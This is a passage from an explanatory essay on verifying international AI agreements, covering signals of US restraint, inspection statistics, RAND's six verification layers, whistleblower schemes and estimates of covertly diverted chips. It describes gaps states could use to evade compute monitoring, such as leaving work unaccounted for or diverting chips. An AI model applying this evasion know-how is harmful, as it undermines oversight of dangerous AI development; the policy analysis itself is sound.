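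Patell and Guest examine what the United States could do to show that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. A state planning to dominate others would be much less likely to send a good signal of restraint than a state with no such plan, so the signal's likelihood ratio would be well below 1.

Credible signals of restraint are hard to find because AI might change the incentives of the state sending them. A promise backed by reputation or money works only while breaking it would hurt, and a state that had become overwhelmingly powerful might no longer care about losing either. A sum that is very large by today's standards could seem trivial after an AI-driven economic boom. Even a government that made its promise sincerely may be tempted to break it once dominance is within reach.

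Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs, which the sender recovers by behaving well. For instance, the United States could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its commitment. The deposit would have to be worth more than the gains from dominance, which may be impossible. Such a scheme has little precedent, so a state's refusal to join one would reveal almost nothing about its aims.

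Developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Patell and Guest think this would have some value as a signal even if Americans could easily get round it. It might also create a small indicator, since outsiders would notice if a developer deleted the clause from a published specification. But outsiders would learn nothing this way about a military version with an unpublished specification.

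The most ambitious idea is a foreclosure guarantee, which would make it impossible for the United States to use its AI in this way. Rivals would have to be sure that every known American system lacked the ability or the tendency to help, and that no unknown system existed. Patell and Guest consider both claims hard to verify. A model covered by the guarantee might also help invent a weapon that works without the model, or build a successor that has no guarantee. They conclude that restraint would be hard to make credible if everyone were certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power, but more feasible if rivals were unsure, because a modest reassurance might then be enough to keep them from attacking.

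### How an agreement changes the evidence

Agreements can make indicators more informative by removing innocent explanations. A large data centre is weak evidence of a real move today because so many companies build them. If the United States and China agreed to declare every large site, an undeclared one would be hard to explain as ordinary business.

Inspections under an agreement might produce convincing accusations long before they provided much reassurance. If inspectors found an undeclared site in 20 per cent of the states that were cheating and 1 per cent of those that were not, the likelihood ratio would be 20. A find would then raise the estimated probability that a state was cheating from 5 per cent to about 51 per cent. Finding nothing would lower it only to about 4 per cent, because inspectors would miss most of the cheats.

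*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, proposes six layers of checks. It covers only activities that use thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | New discriminator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers | Yes, activity that contradicts a declaration |
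| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides check the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Yes, for the same reason |
| Sensors | Meters estimate how much work a site did, for comparison with what it declared | Needs computers that both sides trust | Yes, computing that nobody can account for |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are | Partly, since reports would be more frequent and easier to check |
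| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People may lie successfully | Yes, a refusal to make staff available |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy as they do now | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | No |

The accounting behind the sensors could provide reassurance as well as evidence of a violation. Under the earlier assumption about useful speed, 100,000 H100s can perform about 10²⁶ operations in a month, enough to train one of the larger models of 2026. If inspectors could account for 95 per cent of that work, the remaining 5 per cent would take about 20 months to add up to such a training run. To finish much sooner, the site's owner would have to leave a larger share unaccounted for, which inspectors would notice.

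Outsiders can rarely tell training from ordinary use now. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest making this easier by limiting how much data can flow in and out of small groups of chips. The groups could still answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently join together for a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the developer's code.

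Governments could soon start sending inspectors to data centres to count the chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical access can often take the place of missing technology, but they also judge that most of the methods they studied need years of research first. The RAND researchers similarly expect states to be able to get round the chip features, taps and sensors until these improve substantially. People-based checks could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work. Although the scheme treats its six layers as largely independent, one well-enforced secrecy order could weaken whistleblowing, interviews and spying at the same time.

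These checks would mostly reveal movement towards a capability threshold or very large-scale deployment. A military unit running a finished model against a few foreign networks would fall well below the scheme's limit. Inspectors could detect this use only by looking at what military computers were doing, which few governments would allow.

### Whistleblowers and secret projects

A secret project would not declare its chips or admit inspectors. Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help verify a ban on certain kinds of AI research. Eight deal with covert projects, 12 with declared organisations, five with the use of declared chips and three with preventing dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher ranks the mechanisms within each group by informally weighing their costs and benefits. Whistleblowers come first for covert projects, followed by intelligence work, interviews and international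 search warrants.

Scher's model for rewarding whistleblowers is a programme run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A scheme for AI might also offer asylum to a whistleblower's family. Large rewards could attract invented stories, but the SEC pays from money it has recovered, so a false report should earn nothing.

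How well this works depends heavily on the number of people who know the secret. If each would report independently with the same probability, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − chance that one person reports)ⁿ

If each person independently has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting their project, a project of 3,000 people would produce at least one report about 95 per cent of the time, and a project of 50 people about 5 per cent of the time. Assuming independence is optimistic, because an organisation chooses its staff for loyalty and frightens them all in the same way.

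Automating AI research will weaken this source of evidence. Scher points out that most AI research now needs both experts and compute, but that compute alone may be enough once AI can do the research. A secret project could then have very few human members, and incentives such as rewards or protection for their families would not apply to its AI researchers. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing models that refuse to help break international agreements. They think a few years of work would probably make this feasible for current systems, but that it may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

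A ban on frontier research could make any research that continued easier to interpret, because those doing it would have fewer innocent explanations. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. Countries may not use the strongest legal tools they have, however. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever done so. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how easily countries could verify such a ban.

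The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, has tried to estimate how large a secret project might be. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China track chips and slow AI development together. Under it, chip factories would sell only to licensed customers, and both countries would take part in the audits. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

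The small remainder could still be a lot of compute. The project estimates that a well-run Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This 80 per cent interval assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently. In one branch of the story, the secret project has about 500,000 of the world's roughly 200 million H100-equivalents, which is about six times the estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus.

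In that branch the secret project advances slowly because it has far less compute than everyone else. This conclusion depends on how much progress comes from compute and how much from algorithms, which could leak to the secret project or might be reinvented by its staff. The AI Futures Project says that many of its team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and that they are still substantially uncertain. It lists covert projects, including ways to detect them, among the subjects where more research would help most.
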